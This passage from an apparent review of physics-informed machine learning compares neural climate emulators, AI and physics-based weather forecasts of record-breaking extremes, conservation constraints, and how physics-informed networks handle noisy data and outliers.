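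Neither NeuralGCM nor ACE2 tracks soil moisture, so neither has the structure to learn how a dry spring leads to a hot summer. Zhang (2026), in *AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory*, measured how strongly summer evaporation depends on rain that fell two to four weeks earlier. NeuralGCM kept 19% of the correlation found in its training data, and three versions of ACE2 kept 17% to 23%. A dynamical core describes the movement of air, so it does not capture a warming response that depends on the soil.

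### Rain that depends only on nearby air

Changing one network's design while keeping its data the same is a cleaner test of structure. Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2026) did this with ACE in *Examining Fast Radiatively Driven Responses Using Machine-Learning Weather Emulators*. They took a version trained on 40 simulated years that repeat the climate of about 2010, then examined how global rainfall changes in the weeks after a sudden rise in CO2.

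Extra CO2 is expected to reduce rainfall. Air loses heat by radiating it to space and gains heat when vapour condenses into rain, and the two roughly balance. Extra CO2 reduces the heat loss, so less rain is needed to balance it. The sea barely warms in the first month, so the relevant physics is already present in today's weather.

ACE had no CO2 input, so Mahesh and colleagues added a physics-based radiation code. At each six-hour step, the code calculated how much the extra CO2 would heat the air, about 0.1 K a day in the lower atmosphere, and they added that heating to the network's temperatures. The standard network responded incorrectly. It mixes information from the whole globe before predicting rain, and they suspect that this mixing fails when the whole globe warms slightly at once, which never happens in the training data.

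They then redesigned the network so that rain and evaporation depend only on the air in and immediately around each column, as in conventional climate models. Trained on the same data, the new network predicted the right direction and size of the change for both reduced and increased CO2. NeuralGCM's network also works column by column, so this design choice, rather than the equations of motion, might explain part of its advantage over ACE2.

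The test lasted a month with sea temperatures unchanged, so it provides little evidence about a warmer ocean. Clark and colleagues note that nobody has shown the method working in long runs where the ocean warms in response. The redesigned network got average global rainfall right but the balance between land and sea partly wrong.

### Inputs that shift less

A different approach keeps the same forecasting task but changes the network's inputs. It comes from work on networks that replace a climate model's formulas for clouds and convection. *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* describes an earlier network of this kind that worked well in climates 1 to 2 K warmer than its training climate but made large errors at 4 K. A later version obeyed conservation laws to machine precision but also made large errors.

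Neural atmosphere models have trouble with imposed warming because it pushes their inputs outside the training range. At sea level, air at 80% relative humidity holds about 16 grams of vapour per kilogram at 25 °C and about 20 at 29 °C. If the wettest air in the training data held 18 grams, an ordinary day in the warmer climate is out-of-distribution. Relative humidity is 0.8 in both cases, so using it in place of specific humidity keeps the humidity input within the training range.

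Temperature needs a different replacement. A storm depends on whether air rising from the surface stays warmer, and so lighter, than the air around it. The researchers therefore replaced the temperature at each height with the buoyancy of an idealised rising plume that doesn't mix with its surroundings. Suppose the air 10 km up warms by 8 K, and a plume from the warmer and moister surface also arrives there 8 K warmer. The temperature is then far outside its old range, but the buoyancy is unchanged.

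*Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* ranked the candidate transformations by how well networks generalised from a cold simulation to a present-day one in a single climate model. It then checked the ranking in warmer simulations and in two other models. Ranking the transformations before running these checks avoided a common source of bias.

In *CERA*, Liu and O'Gorman (2025) report more recent cross-climate figures, using these inputs as a baseline for their own method. They trained networks on a simulated ocean-covered planet and tested them on the same planet with the sea surface 4 K warmer. The score is R² (the same formula as the NSE), averaged over the outputs.

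| Inputs | R², training climate | R², +4 K |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature and water content | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Plume buoyancy and relative humidity | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| CERA | 0.75 | 0.53 |

The physical inputs did not reduce skill in the training climate, and they recovered a little under half of the skill the ordinary network lost under warming. Using them required knowledge of which quantities matter for convection, but no warm-climate data.

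CERA tries to learn such a transformation instead of deriving it. It works as follows:

1. An encoder turns the temperature and water content at each height into three numbers.
2. A decoder has to reconstruct the original values from these numbers, in both climates, which discourages the encoder from discarding information.
3. A penalty pulls the present and warm distributions of two of the three numbers together. It sorts the values from each climate and measures the gaps between matching pairs, so the values 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4 are 1 apart.
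4. A predictor uses those two numbers at every height to calculate the effects of clouds and rain. It learns only from present-climate answers.

The third number holds whatever can't be made to look alike in both climates, and the predictor never sees it.

CERA needs inputs from the warm climate but no outputs. Liu and O'Gorman suggest that these inputs could come from a climate model or from observed weather with warming added. This helps because the temperature and humidity of future air are easier to estimate than the behavior of its clouds. CERA's weakness is its penalty, which matches the distributions of encoded inputs from the two climates without checking that states with similar encodings behave similarly. The encoder may therefore represent a new kind of storm in the warm climate as if it were a familiar one.

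At +4 K, the ordinary network produced far too much extreme tropical rain and the network with physical inputs produced too little, while CERA closely matched the frequency of the most extreme rain. However, CERA lost skill in the lowest layer of the tropical atmosphere. When Liu and O'Gorman repeated the comparison with radiative heating included, CERA and the network with physical inputs did about equally well at +4 K. The network with physical inputs also gave the most consistent results across five training runs. Without the penalty, CERA still beat the ordinary network, but by a smaller margin and less reliably.

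All of these scores are for single predictions from correct inputs. Liu and O'Gorman have not yet run CERA inside a climate model, where each error would change the next input. The warm and cold data also came from the same simulator, so the test does not include a shift from simulation to the real world.

### Simulations that separate sea temperature from CO2

Clark and colleagues instead gave ACE training data with combinations of sea temperature and CO2 that the historical record doesn't contain. They produced the data with SHiELD, a physics-based model, in nine five-year simulations. In each simulation, the sea warmed by 1 K a year, and CO2 jumped every 30 days to a random level between a quarter and four times a central value. The central value was the recent concentration, twice that, or four times that.

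They then trained networks with and without these simulations, and with and without a new constraint that conserves global energy. They trained each of the four combinations twice, from different random weights. Every network was trained on 90 simulated years, so these simulations replaced other data instead of adding to it. This ablation separates the effect of the constraint from the effect of the training data, which a comparison between NeuralGCM and ACE2 can't do.

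The energy constraint is simple. After each six-hour step it compares the energy the atmosphere gained with the energy it should have gained from sunlight, heat radiation and the surface, and then adds the same temperature correction everywhere:

corrected temperature = predicted temperature + (expected energy gain − predicted energy gain) / (heat capacity of the atmosphere)

SHiELD doesn't conserve energy perfectly. It gains an unexplained 1.13 watts per square metre, which Clark and colleagues had to include in the constraint so that the network would match its reference.

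At +4 K, the network trained on the varied data with the energy constraint reproduced SHiELD's pattern of surface warming with a typical error of 0.22 K, whereas the earlier ACE2 had cooled the land. The newer design helped somewhat without the varied data, but accurate results required that data. The energy constraint made no consistent difference.

Another experiment quadrupled CO2 suddenly, with a simple ocean that could warm in response. An older version of ACE, trained only on climates that had already adjusted to their CO2 level, jumped almost at once to the fully warmed state. The energy constraint slowed the jump but didn't fix it. Networks trained on the varied data got the timing right and approximately conserved energy even without the constraint.

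One of the older constraints made the rainfall forecast worse in this experiment. Global rainfall in the older version fell by almost 1 mm a day, about ten times too much. The network was wrongly adding large amounts of vapour to the air, and the correction that balances the global water budget compensated by cutting the rain. Suppose 3 mm evaporates in a day and the network correctly predicts 3 mm of rain, but it also wrongly stores an extra 1 mm of vapour. The correction leaves the stored vapour alone and reduces the rain to 2 mm, which balances the budget but spoils an accurate rain forecast. The same thing happened in the earlier projection example, where correcting a total spoiled the output that had been right.

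The 0.22 K error came after adding simulations that warmed the sea by up to 5 K, so the +4 K test was within the range of the training data. This remedy works by removing the distribution shift, and it gives no reason to expect good results at +8 K. The network also learns the simulator's faults. Zhang found that it reproduced SHiELD's number of hot days on land to within 1.4%, but SHiELD produces 1.2 to 3.2 times as many hot days as ERA5, depending on the threshold. A version of ACE2 trained on ERA5 generally matched the observed number. Long runs can also go wrong. In one of four 1,000-year simulations, the retrained network's stratosphere changed abruptly in year 506, and the surface then warmed by 1.6 K in about eight years.

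### Structure or data

The methods differ in how much physics they build in and how much they need to know about a warmer climate.

| Method | Physical structure | Data from warm climates | Result under the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE2 | mass and water budgets | none | cools parts of the land at +2 K |
| NeuralGCM | equations of motion, column-by-column network | none | good at +2 K, nearly 30% too little warming at +4 K |
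| ACE with local rain and a radiation code | mass and water budgets, radiation, local rain | none | right fast change in global rain after a change in CO2 |
| Buoyancy and relative humidity as inputs | knowledge of what drives convection | none | R² of 0.46 at +4 K, against 0.26 |
| CERA | almost none | inputs only | R² of 0.53 at +4 K |
| Retrained ACE | mass, water and energy budgets | full simulations, up to about +5 K | typical error of 0.22 K at +4 K |

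The results in the last column measure different things, so they don't rank the methods. The ablations are more informative. Conserving energy made little difference once the data were varied enough, and conserving mass and water did not stop ACE2 from cooling the land. These global totals, like a river basin's water budget, constrain only a small part of the prediction. More specific structure helped. Using local rain, relative humidity and buoyancy builds into the network which quantities a process depends on, and the cap on evaporation in the Great Lakes river network worked in the same way.

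Where a trusted simulator exists, training on varied simulations is more effective than adding physical structure, and Clark and colleagues needed no more simulated data than they had with the earlier, less varied simulations. But a network trained this way can be no better than the simulator, and simulators disagree about future warming mainly because they treat clouds and convection differently. Physical structure also works with a network trained on the observed climate, where no one can produce varied data by rerunning history with a different level of CO2.

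Clark and colleagues acknowledge that hybrids may have an advantage here because their physical equations still hold in a warmer climate, but add that it is hard to separate the learned processes cleanly from the physical ones. They suggest testing how much architecture matters by training different designs on output from the same physics-based model, so that the right answer under warming is known. Henn and colleagues already gave NeuralGCM and ACE2.1 the same training data and sea temperatures, but ERA5 doesn't contain the right answer for a sea that is 4 K warmer.

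## Forecasts of record-breaking weather

Much of the case for building physics into networks rests on the assumption that networks trained on data alone fail beyond their training range. Record-breaking weather can be used to test this, because records for heat, cold and wind are broken every year and researchers can compare each model's forecasts with observations. They can't do this for a sea that is 4 K warmer, which nobody has observed. In 2026, several groups tested the assumption on record-breaking weather and reached opposite conclusions.

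### Errors that grow with the size of the record

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three unconstrained networks (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The study found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for each land grid cell and calendar month, and counted any later value beyond these as a record. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although one heatwave can set records in many neighbouring cells.

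Over all days, the networks mostly beat HRES, except Pangu-Weather on temperature. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had the smaller error at almost every forecast length, and the same was true in 2018. The gap was widest for short forecasts and narrowed beyond five days.

The networks forecast heat records too cool and cold records too warm, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. They also forecast too few records. HRES's error on cold records hardly changed with the margin, and HRES underestimated heat and wind records only mildly. Zhang and colleagues infer that the networks' forecasts have a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data, and that HRES has no such cap because its equations hold in any weather.

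### Strong cyclones removed from training

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled experiment in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They trained several copies of FourCastNet, another unconstrained weather network, including one on all the data and one on data without category 3 to 5 cyclones. The two were about equally accurate on global weather, but the one trained without strong cyclones could not accurately forecast category 5 storms. The copies shared a design and a training loss, so the missing storms probably caused the failure. This is good evidence that an unconstrained network can't extrapolate from weak storms to the strongest ones.

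Other copies were trained without the strong cyclones of just one ocean basin. They kept some skill on category 5 storms there, presumably because they had learned from storms elsewhere. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), a review, similarly notes that record weather in one place may have good analogues in another. In the same way, a record storm in a dry river basin may be ordinary for a neural network that has also trained on wet basins. Some of the records in the study by Zhang and colleagues may not have been new to GraphCast even locally, because the version that made the 2020 forecasts had trained on data up to 2019, two years past the end of the period that defined the records.

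*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) still lists unprecedented extremes among the known failures of AI weather models. Sun is also a co-author.

### Why an average misses records

A network that gives a single forecast usually learns by minimising squared error or a similar measure, such as absolute error. Suppose today's weather leaves two equally likely temperatures for Friday, 38 °C and 42 °C. A forecast of 40 °C is wrong by 2 °C either way, so its average squared error is 4. A forecast of 42 °C is right half the time and wrong by 4 °C the other half, so its average squared error is 8. Minimising squared error therefore pushes the network towards 40 °C, the average, even though that temperature won't occur.

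Suppose the record is 41 °C and a researcher scores only the days that broke it, all of which reached 42 °C. The forecast of 40 °C looks too cool every time, while a model that always forecasts 42 °C looks perfect, even though it raises a false alarm on every other Friday. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma.

This kind of selection can also produce errors that grow with the margin. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Beyond the record* for an ideal forecast of the average. If 36, 38, 40, 42 and 44 °C are equally likely, the best forecast of the average is 40 °C, which is 2 °C too low when the outcome is 42 °C and 4 °C too low when it is 44 °C.

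| Days scored | Average outcome | Error of the 40 °C forecast |
|---|---|---|
| All | 40 | 0 |
| Above 39 °C | 42 | −2 |
| Above 41 °C | 43 | −3 |
| Above 43 °C | 44 | −4 |

This forecast has no upper limit and would be higher in hotter conditions. Its error grows only because of which days the researcher kept. The networks in the study by Zhang and colleagues may have a limit, but growing error is not enough to show that they do.

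HRES avoids this problem because it runs a single simulation from one estimate of today's weather, so it forecasts one possible future instead of an average of them. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, compared it with the average of ECMWF's ensemble, which is 50 runs of the same physics-based system from slightly different starting states. On heat records, HRES forecast higher temperatures than the ensemble average more than 80% of the time and had a much smaller error. HRES also runs on a finer grid, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, the average of a physics-based ensemble does badly on record days for the same reason as a network trained on squared error.

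Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid the forecaster's dilemma. In one check, they kept only the cases in which both HRES and an operational version of GraphCast forecast a record, and HRES was still more accurate. That check has a different weakness, the data they used as the truth.

### Scoring a whole range of outcomes

Wessel and colleagues and Van Velthoven and colleagues avoid averages by comparing ensembles with ensembles. Newer networks produce dozens of different forecasts for the same day. The usual way to score such a set is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), for which lower is better:

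CRPS = average distance from the members to the observation − ½ × average distance between two members drawn at random

The first term penalises members that are far from what happened. The second rewards spread, so an ensemble that reflects the real uncertainty scores better than an overconfident one. For a single forecast, the second term is zero and the CRPS is the absolute error.

On the Friday that will reach either 38 °C or 42 °C, half the members might forecast each value. If the day reaches 42 °C, their average error is 2 °C. Two members drawn at random differ by 4 °C half the time and agree otherwise, so their average difference is also 2 °C. The score subtracts half of that average difference from the average error, which gives 2 − 1 = 1 °C.

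| Forecast | CRPS if 42 °C | CRPS if 38 °C | Average CRPS | Average CRPS, records only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 °C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 42 °C | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Half the members at 38 °C, half at 42 °C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

On hot days alone, the forecast of 42 °C would win. Over all days, the ensemble wins.

The last column uses a version of the score that focuses on records without discarding any days. Before scoring, it raises every forecast and observation below the record of 41 °C to 41 °C, so differences between ordinary temperatures don't count. Missed records and false alarms still worsen the score. Both groups also used the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and what happened (1 for a record, 0 for none).

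### AI ensembles against the physics-based ensemble

Wessel and colleagues tested forecasts of heat over land in 2022, up to five days ahead. They used two AI ensembles from Google, WeatherGen (the operational version of GenCast) and WeatherNext 2. They also included the physics-based ensemble after a simple statistical correction that shifts and widens it at each location. They fitted this correction to forecasts from 2018 and 2019. The Brier scores in the table are for three-day forecasts.

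| Ensemble | Heat records above every member | Improvement in Brier score for records | Records observed for each one forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 39–45% | (reference) | 1.48 |
| Physics-based, corrected | 9–16% | 14% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% | 0.97 |

The physics-based ensemble completely missed about two in five heat records. The AI ensembles missed far fewer and forecast about the right number of records. The average of each AI ensemble was also more accurate on record days, with an error of 1.4 to 2.9 K, compared with 2.8 to 4.1 K for the physics-based average.

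The first column can mislead because it again covers only days that broke records, and an ensemble can miss fewer records simply by spreading its forecasts too widely. The corrected physics-based ensemble did this to some extent, since it forecast more records than occurred. Its Brier score still improved, which shows that part of the original ensemble's error came from local bias and too little spread. A formula with a few coefficients can reduce both.

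Another limit of the test is that it defined records from 1979 to 2017, but WeatherNext 2 had trained on data through 2021, so some of the 2022 records may not have gone beyond the local extremes in its training data. Van Velthoven and colleagues defined records from 1979 to 2021 instead, and tested four AI ensembles over land in 2022, two to ten days ahead, on a coarser grid. They measured a record's depth, or how far it goes beyond the old record, in units of how much that month's extreme usually varies from year to year. If the July record is 36 °C and the July maximum typically varies by 1.5 °C, a new record of 39 °C has a depth of 2.

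At two days, the AI ensembles improved on the physics-based ensemble's record CRPS for heat by 18% to 34% at the old record and by 55% to 62% at depth 2. At ten days, the gains were 2% to 10% at the old record and 26% to 46% at depth 2. Taken alone, these results show the AI ensembles' advantage growing as conditions move further from their training data.

But only 28 combinations of grid cell and time reached depth 2, and some of those probably belong to the same heatwave. The physics-based ensemble also forecast heat of that depth about eight times too often, so much of the AI advantage came from raising fewer false alarms. For WeatherNext 2, about 99% of the gain at the old record came from days without a record. On the 28 cases, WeatherNext 2 had an ordinary CRPS 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble's. Avoiding false alarms is a skill, but it is weak evidence that a network can forecast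 how hot an unprecedented day will be.

The cold cases are better evidence on this point. At depth 2, all four AI ensembles did better than the physics-based one on the 203 cold cases that occurred, and WeatherNext 2 had roughly half the physics-based ensemble's record CRPS.

For wind, the AI ensembles' advantage shrank with depth. At the old record, three of the four beat the physics-based ensemble, by 16% to 19% in two-day forecasts. In ten-day forecasts at depth 2, two of these three were about 5% worse than the physics-based ensemble, and only ArchesWeatherGen was still better. The fourth, a small version of GenCast, was worse throughout.

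### The truth depends on the dataset

Wessel and colleagues found that the physics-based ensemble forecast too few heat records, while Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it far too often forecast heat that broke the record by a wide margin. The two studies looked at different margins and checked the forecasts against different datasets. Wessel and colleagues mainly used the operational analysis, ECMWF's estimate of the weather at the start of each HRES forecast. Van Velthoven and colleagues mainly used ERA5, which comes from an older version of the same system on a coarser grid.

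ERA5 and the operational analysis agree well on ordinary days but poorly on records. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 appeared in both. Many of the differences are in mountains and along coastlines.

Zhang and colleagues followed the usual practice of scoring each model against the dataset it starts from, ERA5 for the networks and the operational analysis for HRES. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid and scored every model against both datasets. The table gives root mean squared errors of two-day forecasts for records that occurred in ERA5.

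| Model | Heat, against ERA5 (K) | Heat, against operational analysis (K) | Wind, against ERA5 (m/s) | Wind, against operational analysis (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

Whether HRES or the neural networks forecast heat records more accurately depends on the dataset used to judge them, even though the forecasts and events are the same. The result also changed with the dataset when Van Velthoven and colleagues kept only the heat records that both HRES and a given network had forecast, so the earlier check by Zhang and colleagues doesn't settle which is better. HRES was more accurate on observed wind records with either dataset, but among wind records that both models had forecast, the networks were more accurate against ERA5.

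The AI ensembles' results also depend on the reference data. Against ERA5, the two operational AI ensembles lost much of their advantage on heat records, and at some forecast lengths the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score. Wessel and colleagues therefore also checked forecasts against 5,778 weather stations, where the AI ensembles still did better, but by a smaller margin. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours. The AI ensembles completely missed 50% to 52% of station records, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics-based ensemble. Stations are the fairest of the three references because none of these models trained on them directly, although both gridded datasets include their measurements.

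*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) also addresses the problem of averages. It converts each model's single forecasts into the best probability forecasts they allow, then scores those. The ranking of AI and physics-based models stayed much the same as the threshold became more extreme. Because the conversion uses the test data, the scores measure how much information the forecasts contain, and a forecaster could not count on matching them on new weather.

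### Cyclones in the right place but too weak

Wind is also the weak point in forecasts of tropical cyclones. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested AI ensembles on 178 storms that reached hurricane strength. Of the 41 storms they could score in 2025, WeatherNext 2 forecast the storm's position better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90%, and operational GenCast for 78%.

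Both networks underestimated the strongest winds at short and intermediate forecast lengths, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the operational analysis. The networks' winds and pressures were closer to those in ERA5, which is known to underestimate cyclone winds, even though both networks were later trained on the operational analysis. The training data may therefore be partly responsible. A physical law can't restore strong winds that were smoothed out of the training target unless it determines how strong those winds should be.

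Without a physical constraint, the networks still learned that stronger cyclones have lower central pressure. The rank correlation between wind and pressure was −0.83 and −0.84 in the two AI ensembles, close to the −0.88 in the operational analysis, although the ensembles' storms were too weak.

So for heat, a local record is a poor guide to where a network will fail. Sun and colleagues' finding about storms with no analogue anywhere in the training data still holds, and Wessel and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out such a limit.

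### A test of conservation laws in FuXi

Measuring the effect of a physical constraint requires comparing the same network with and without the constraint. These studies compare a physics-based model with a network, so they don't measure that effect.

Sha, Schreck and colleagues (2025), in *Improving AI Weather Prediction Models Using Global Mass and Energy Conservation Schemes*, made such a test with FuXi on a grid of about 100 km. They trained one version as usual and another with four corrections applied in order after every six-hour step:

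1. Set negative humidity and rainfall to zero.
2. Adjust humidity so that the global mass of dry air stays constant.
3. Multiply rainfall everywhere by one factor so that the global water budget balances.
4. Multiply temperature everywhere by one factor so that the global energy budget balances.

The corrections were part of training, so the network could adapt to them. Sha and colleagues trained both versions on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2018 and tested them on 2020 and 2021.

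The constrained version's errors in the dry-air budget were 80% to 95% smaller than the unconstrained version's, and its energy imbalance was around 10⁹ watts instead of around 10¹⁶. Rain forecasts improved most. On a score that sorts days into dry, light and heavy rain, the unconstrained version was roughly 20% worse than HRES for the first two days. The constrained version was only slightly worse than HRES up to day three, and 5% to 7% better after that. The unconstrained network spread drizzle over deserts and other dry places. Once the global total had to balance, that drizzle forced a correction to rain everywhere else, which raised the training loss, so the network learned to avoid the drizzle.

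For pressure, temperature, wind and humidity, the constrained version was more accurate than the unconstrained one from about day four, and its advantage grew with time. The paper's conclusion attributes gains of about 5%, and up to 10% for humidity, to the corrections. However, its results section reports figures of that size as margins over HRES, which the unconstrained FuXi also beat on these variables, so they don't isolate the effect of the corrections. For outgoing heat radiation and the exchange of heat and moisture with the surface, where the paper compares the two versions directly, the constraint reduced the error by 0.3% to 0.5%.

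Sha and colleagues didn't score forecasts of record-breaking weather. The closest they came was mapping the 95th percentile of daily rain at each location, which is exceeded on about one day in 20. They judged that the constrained model handled extreme rain about as well as HRES and the unconstrained model.

There is little reason to expect more from laws about global totals, because correcting a total barely changes the pattern of errors. If a network forecasts a heatwave covering 1% of the globe 3 K too cool and is right everywhere else, the correction warms the whole globe by about 0.03 K and leaves the heatwave 2.97 K too cool. Projection removed much larger errors in the simulated flows because it acted on every small region, whereas this correction acts only on a global total. Sha and colleagues also found that both versions lost fine detail at the same rate as the forecast went on,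 so conservation did not reduce the smoothing that flattens peaks.

Other tests on real weather have the same gap. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that building constraints into ECMWF's own network improved its skill. The earlier version had forecast negative rainfall, too much drizzle, and too little rain above 10 mm.

*PINN-Cast* (Saleem, Salim and Purcell, 2026) uses two penalties as soft constraints in a network with grid cells of about 600 km. One compares the energy of the forecast winds with that of the observed winds, so it is a second measure of error against the data. The other penalizes temperature changes that don't match the heat carried by the wind, but it ignores how grid cells narrow towards the poles. The full model beat two other networks at every forecast length up to 36 hours. But the ablations add the penalties only together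 with two changes to the architecture, so they don't isolate the effect of the physics. The scores are also averages over all weather, so they don't show how well the model forecasts records.

### One hybrid tested on records

There is more reason to expect hybrids to extrapolate, since their equations work locally. The review of extreme-weather forecasts finds that combining machine learning with a physics-based forecast regularly improves on the physics-based forecast alone. The comparison is again with the physics model, and many of these methods only correct its output afterwards, as Wessel and colleagues did with their statistical formula.

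In an appendix, Wessel and colleagues also tested NeuralGCM, the hybrid with a conventional core for large-scale air movement. Its archived forecasts don't include temperature near the ground, so the study scored temperature about 1.5 km up, which is easier to forecast than surface temperature. The test covered 2020 on a coarse grid. NeuralGCM beat the physics-based ensemble at most heat thresholds, but on records the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

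The appendix does not score an unconstrained network on the same variable, so it does not show whether the physical core helped. The planned project *WP-MIP* (2026) will collect AI, hybrid and physics-based forecasts for the same year and examine extremes in them. But one year contains few very rare events, and models from different groups will differ in much more than their physics.

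## Noisy, missing and biased data

The weather networks in the previous section were trained on ERA5, where a weather model has already smoothed out much of the noise and filled the gaps. Data from rain gauges, infrared cameras and medical scanners are rougher. A physical constraint that helps a forecaster cope with random noise, missing values or systematic bias can make it worse at handling one of the others.

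### The weight on the law

Averaging cancels much of the random noise, and a physical law shows which readings to average. Suppose two gauges stand at either end of a short stretch of river with no tributaries. The same water passes both, so the flows a and b should be equal. If the gauges read 9 and 11, a soft constraint chooses the a and b that minimise

(a − 9)² + (b − 11)² + μ × (a − b)²

where μ is the weight on the law. With μ = 0, the fit copies the readings, noise included. With μ = 1 it gives 9.67 and 10.33, and with a very large μ it gives 10 and 10.

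Now suppose a little water seeps into the ground between the gauges, so the true flows differ by 0.5. Full averaging removes that real difference along with the noise. Some algebra gives the weight with the lowest expected error:

best μ = noise variance / (true violation of the law)²

This table gives the expected squared error of the two flows together, for poor gauges (typical error 1) and good ones (typical error 0.1).

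| Weight μ | Poor gauges | Good gauges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.020 |
| 0.04 (best for good gauges) | 1.86 | 0.019 |
| 4 (best for poor gauges) | 1.11 | 0.109 |
| very large | 1.13 | 0.135 |

Choosing the weight that suits the poor gauges makes the error of the good ones about five times as large, while choosing the one that suits the good gauges leaves most of the poor gauges' noise in the fit. A modeller rarely knows the noise level or the size of the seepage, so must again use held-out data to choose the weight.

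*Physics-informed machine learning* (2025) proves a related result for models whose loss also penalises roughness. The error that noise adds is at most

8 × (noise variance / n) × (1 + C × (r + r² / √n))

where n is the number of readings, C is a constant that depends on the problem, and r is the weight on the data divided by the weight on smoothness. A large r ties the model to its readings and lets the noise through. The formula doesn't cover the opposite mistake, a data weight so small that the model ignores the readings.

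### Two solvers, one fragile and one robust

Noise does the most damage when a calculation depends on differences between nearby readings. Heat flows in proportion to how steeply temperature changes, so an error of 0.1 K at one of two points 0.1 mm apart creates a false slope of 1 K per mm. *Physics-informed Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (PIKANs) for noise-robust reconstruction of boiling heat flux* (2026) describes this problem in infrared measurements of boiling. A conventional numerical solver carried the camera's noise into its temperature field, which made the calculated heat flow fluctuate strongly. A physics-informed network, which has to fit the measurements closely but not exactly, removed the small ripples and kept the sharp features. The size of the improvement is uncertain because, as the paper acknowledges, the noise also distorts the numerical solution used as the reference.

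*Wall Shear Stress Reconstruction from Concentration* (Elhadidy, Viknesh and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse for blood flow. It estimated the drag of blood on the wall of a narrowed coronary artery from the spread of a dye, without velocity measurements. The task was to reconstruct a past flow, not to forecast one. One method was a physics-informed network with soft constraints for the flow and the dye. The other ran a full numerical solver and adjusted only the velocities at the artery's inlet until the simulated dye matched the observed dye.

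Elhadidy and colleagues then added random noise of between 1% and 70% of the data's spread. The solver's error rose from 2.5% to 3.0% over that range. The network's error stayed between about 32% and 36% up to 20% noise, then rose to 58% at 40% noise and 71% at 70%. But the network's error was already about 31% on clean data, so noise wasn't its main problem.

The results were probably opposite because the two solvers used their data differently. The boiling solver treated the noisy temperatures as exact. The blood-flow solver fitted a limited set of inlet velocities to all the dye readings at once, which averaged out much of the noise. The network had to find the velocity, pressure and dye throughout the region, so noise could affect its answer in many more ways.

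The test also favoured the blood-flow solver. The dye data came from a simulation run with the same software, and the solver received the artery's exact shape and the dye's injection schedule and diffusion rate. Elhadidy and colleagues ran the solver only once at each noise level. It took 5.7 days on one processor core, while the network took about 13 hours on a graphics chip.

Elhadidy and colleagues also tried the network on noisy, real dye measurements from a laboratory pipe, where the solver couldn't run because nobody had recorded the dye at the inlet. The network's estimate of the drag was only 3.5% below the theoretical value. The equations fixed the shape of the velocity profile, so the network only had to find the average speed. This fits the explanation that noise matters less when there are few unknowns. However, they chose the time window that gave the best reconstruction, so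 the 3.5% error is probably optimistic.

The network's error depended heavily on the terms in its loss and their weights, even with clean data and correct equations. On a simpler flow over a step, the error was 2.7% when the equations applied only near the wall, where the dye data were. Applying them to the rest of the flow as well raised the error above 50% at a tenth of the weight and to around 85% at full weight. Adding two true conditions on the dye at the boundaries raised it from 2.7% to 5.3%. Since every added term was correct, the problem is probably in the training, which has to satisfy more competing terms at once. The kernel results of Doumèche and colleagues suggest the same.

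### Outliers

A faulty sensor can produce wildly wrong readings. Squared error makes them very influential, because one reading that is off by 10 adds as much to the loss as a hundred that are off by 1. Adding a physics penalty to the loss doesn't change this weighting.

Kim and Kang (2026) measured the effect on three simulated equations in *naPINN*. Their networks had to recover the whole solution and any unknown coefficients from sparse readings with irregular noise. Outliers made up 5% to 15% of the readings. Every network had the same kind of physics penalty, and the methods differed mainly in how they treated the data. The table gives relative mean absolute errors, averaged over ten runs.

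| Treatment of the data | Allen–Cahn equation, 5% outliers | Allen–Cahn, 15% | Burgers equation, 5% outliers | Burgers, 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.305 | 0.823 | 0.221 | 0.568 |
| Absolute error | 0.272 | 0.352 | 0.203 | 0.242 |
| Loss designed for outliers | 0.165 | 0.269 | 0.130 | 0.175 |
| naPINN | 0.104 | 0.134 | 0.075 | 0.072 |

With clean data, the standard network's error was 0.066 on the first equation and 0.028 on the second. With 15% outliers, these errors were 12 and 20 times as large, so the physics penalty did little to protect the network. Replacing squared error with absolute error, a change unrelated to physics, cut the error at 15% outliers by more than half.

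Kim and Kang's own method, naPINN, learns which readings to distrust:

1. It trains an ordinary physics-informed network for a while.
2. It measures how far each reading lies from the network's prediction and learns how these gaps are usually distributed.
3. It gives each reading a weight between 0 and 1, which is low if the gap is unusual, and continues training. A charge for every reading it discounts stops it from discarding them all.

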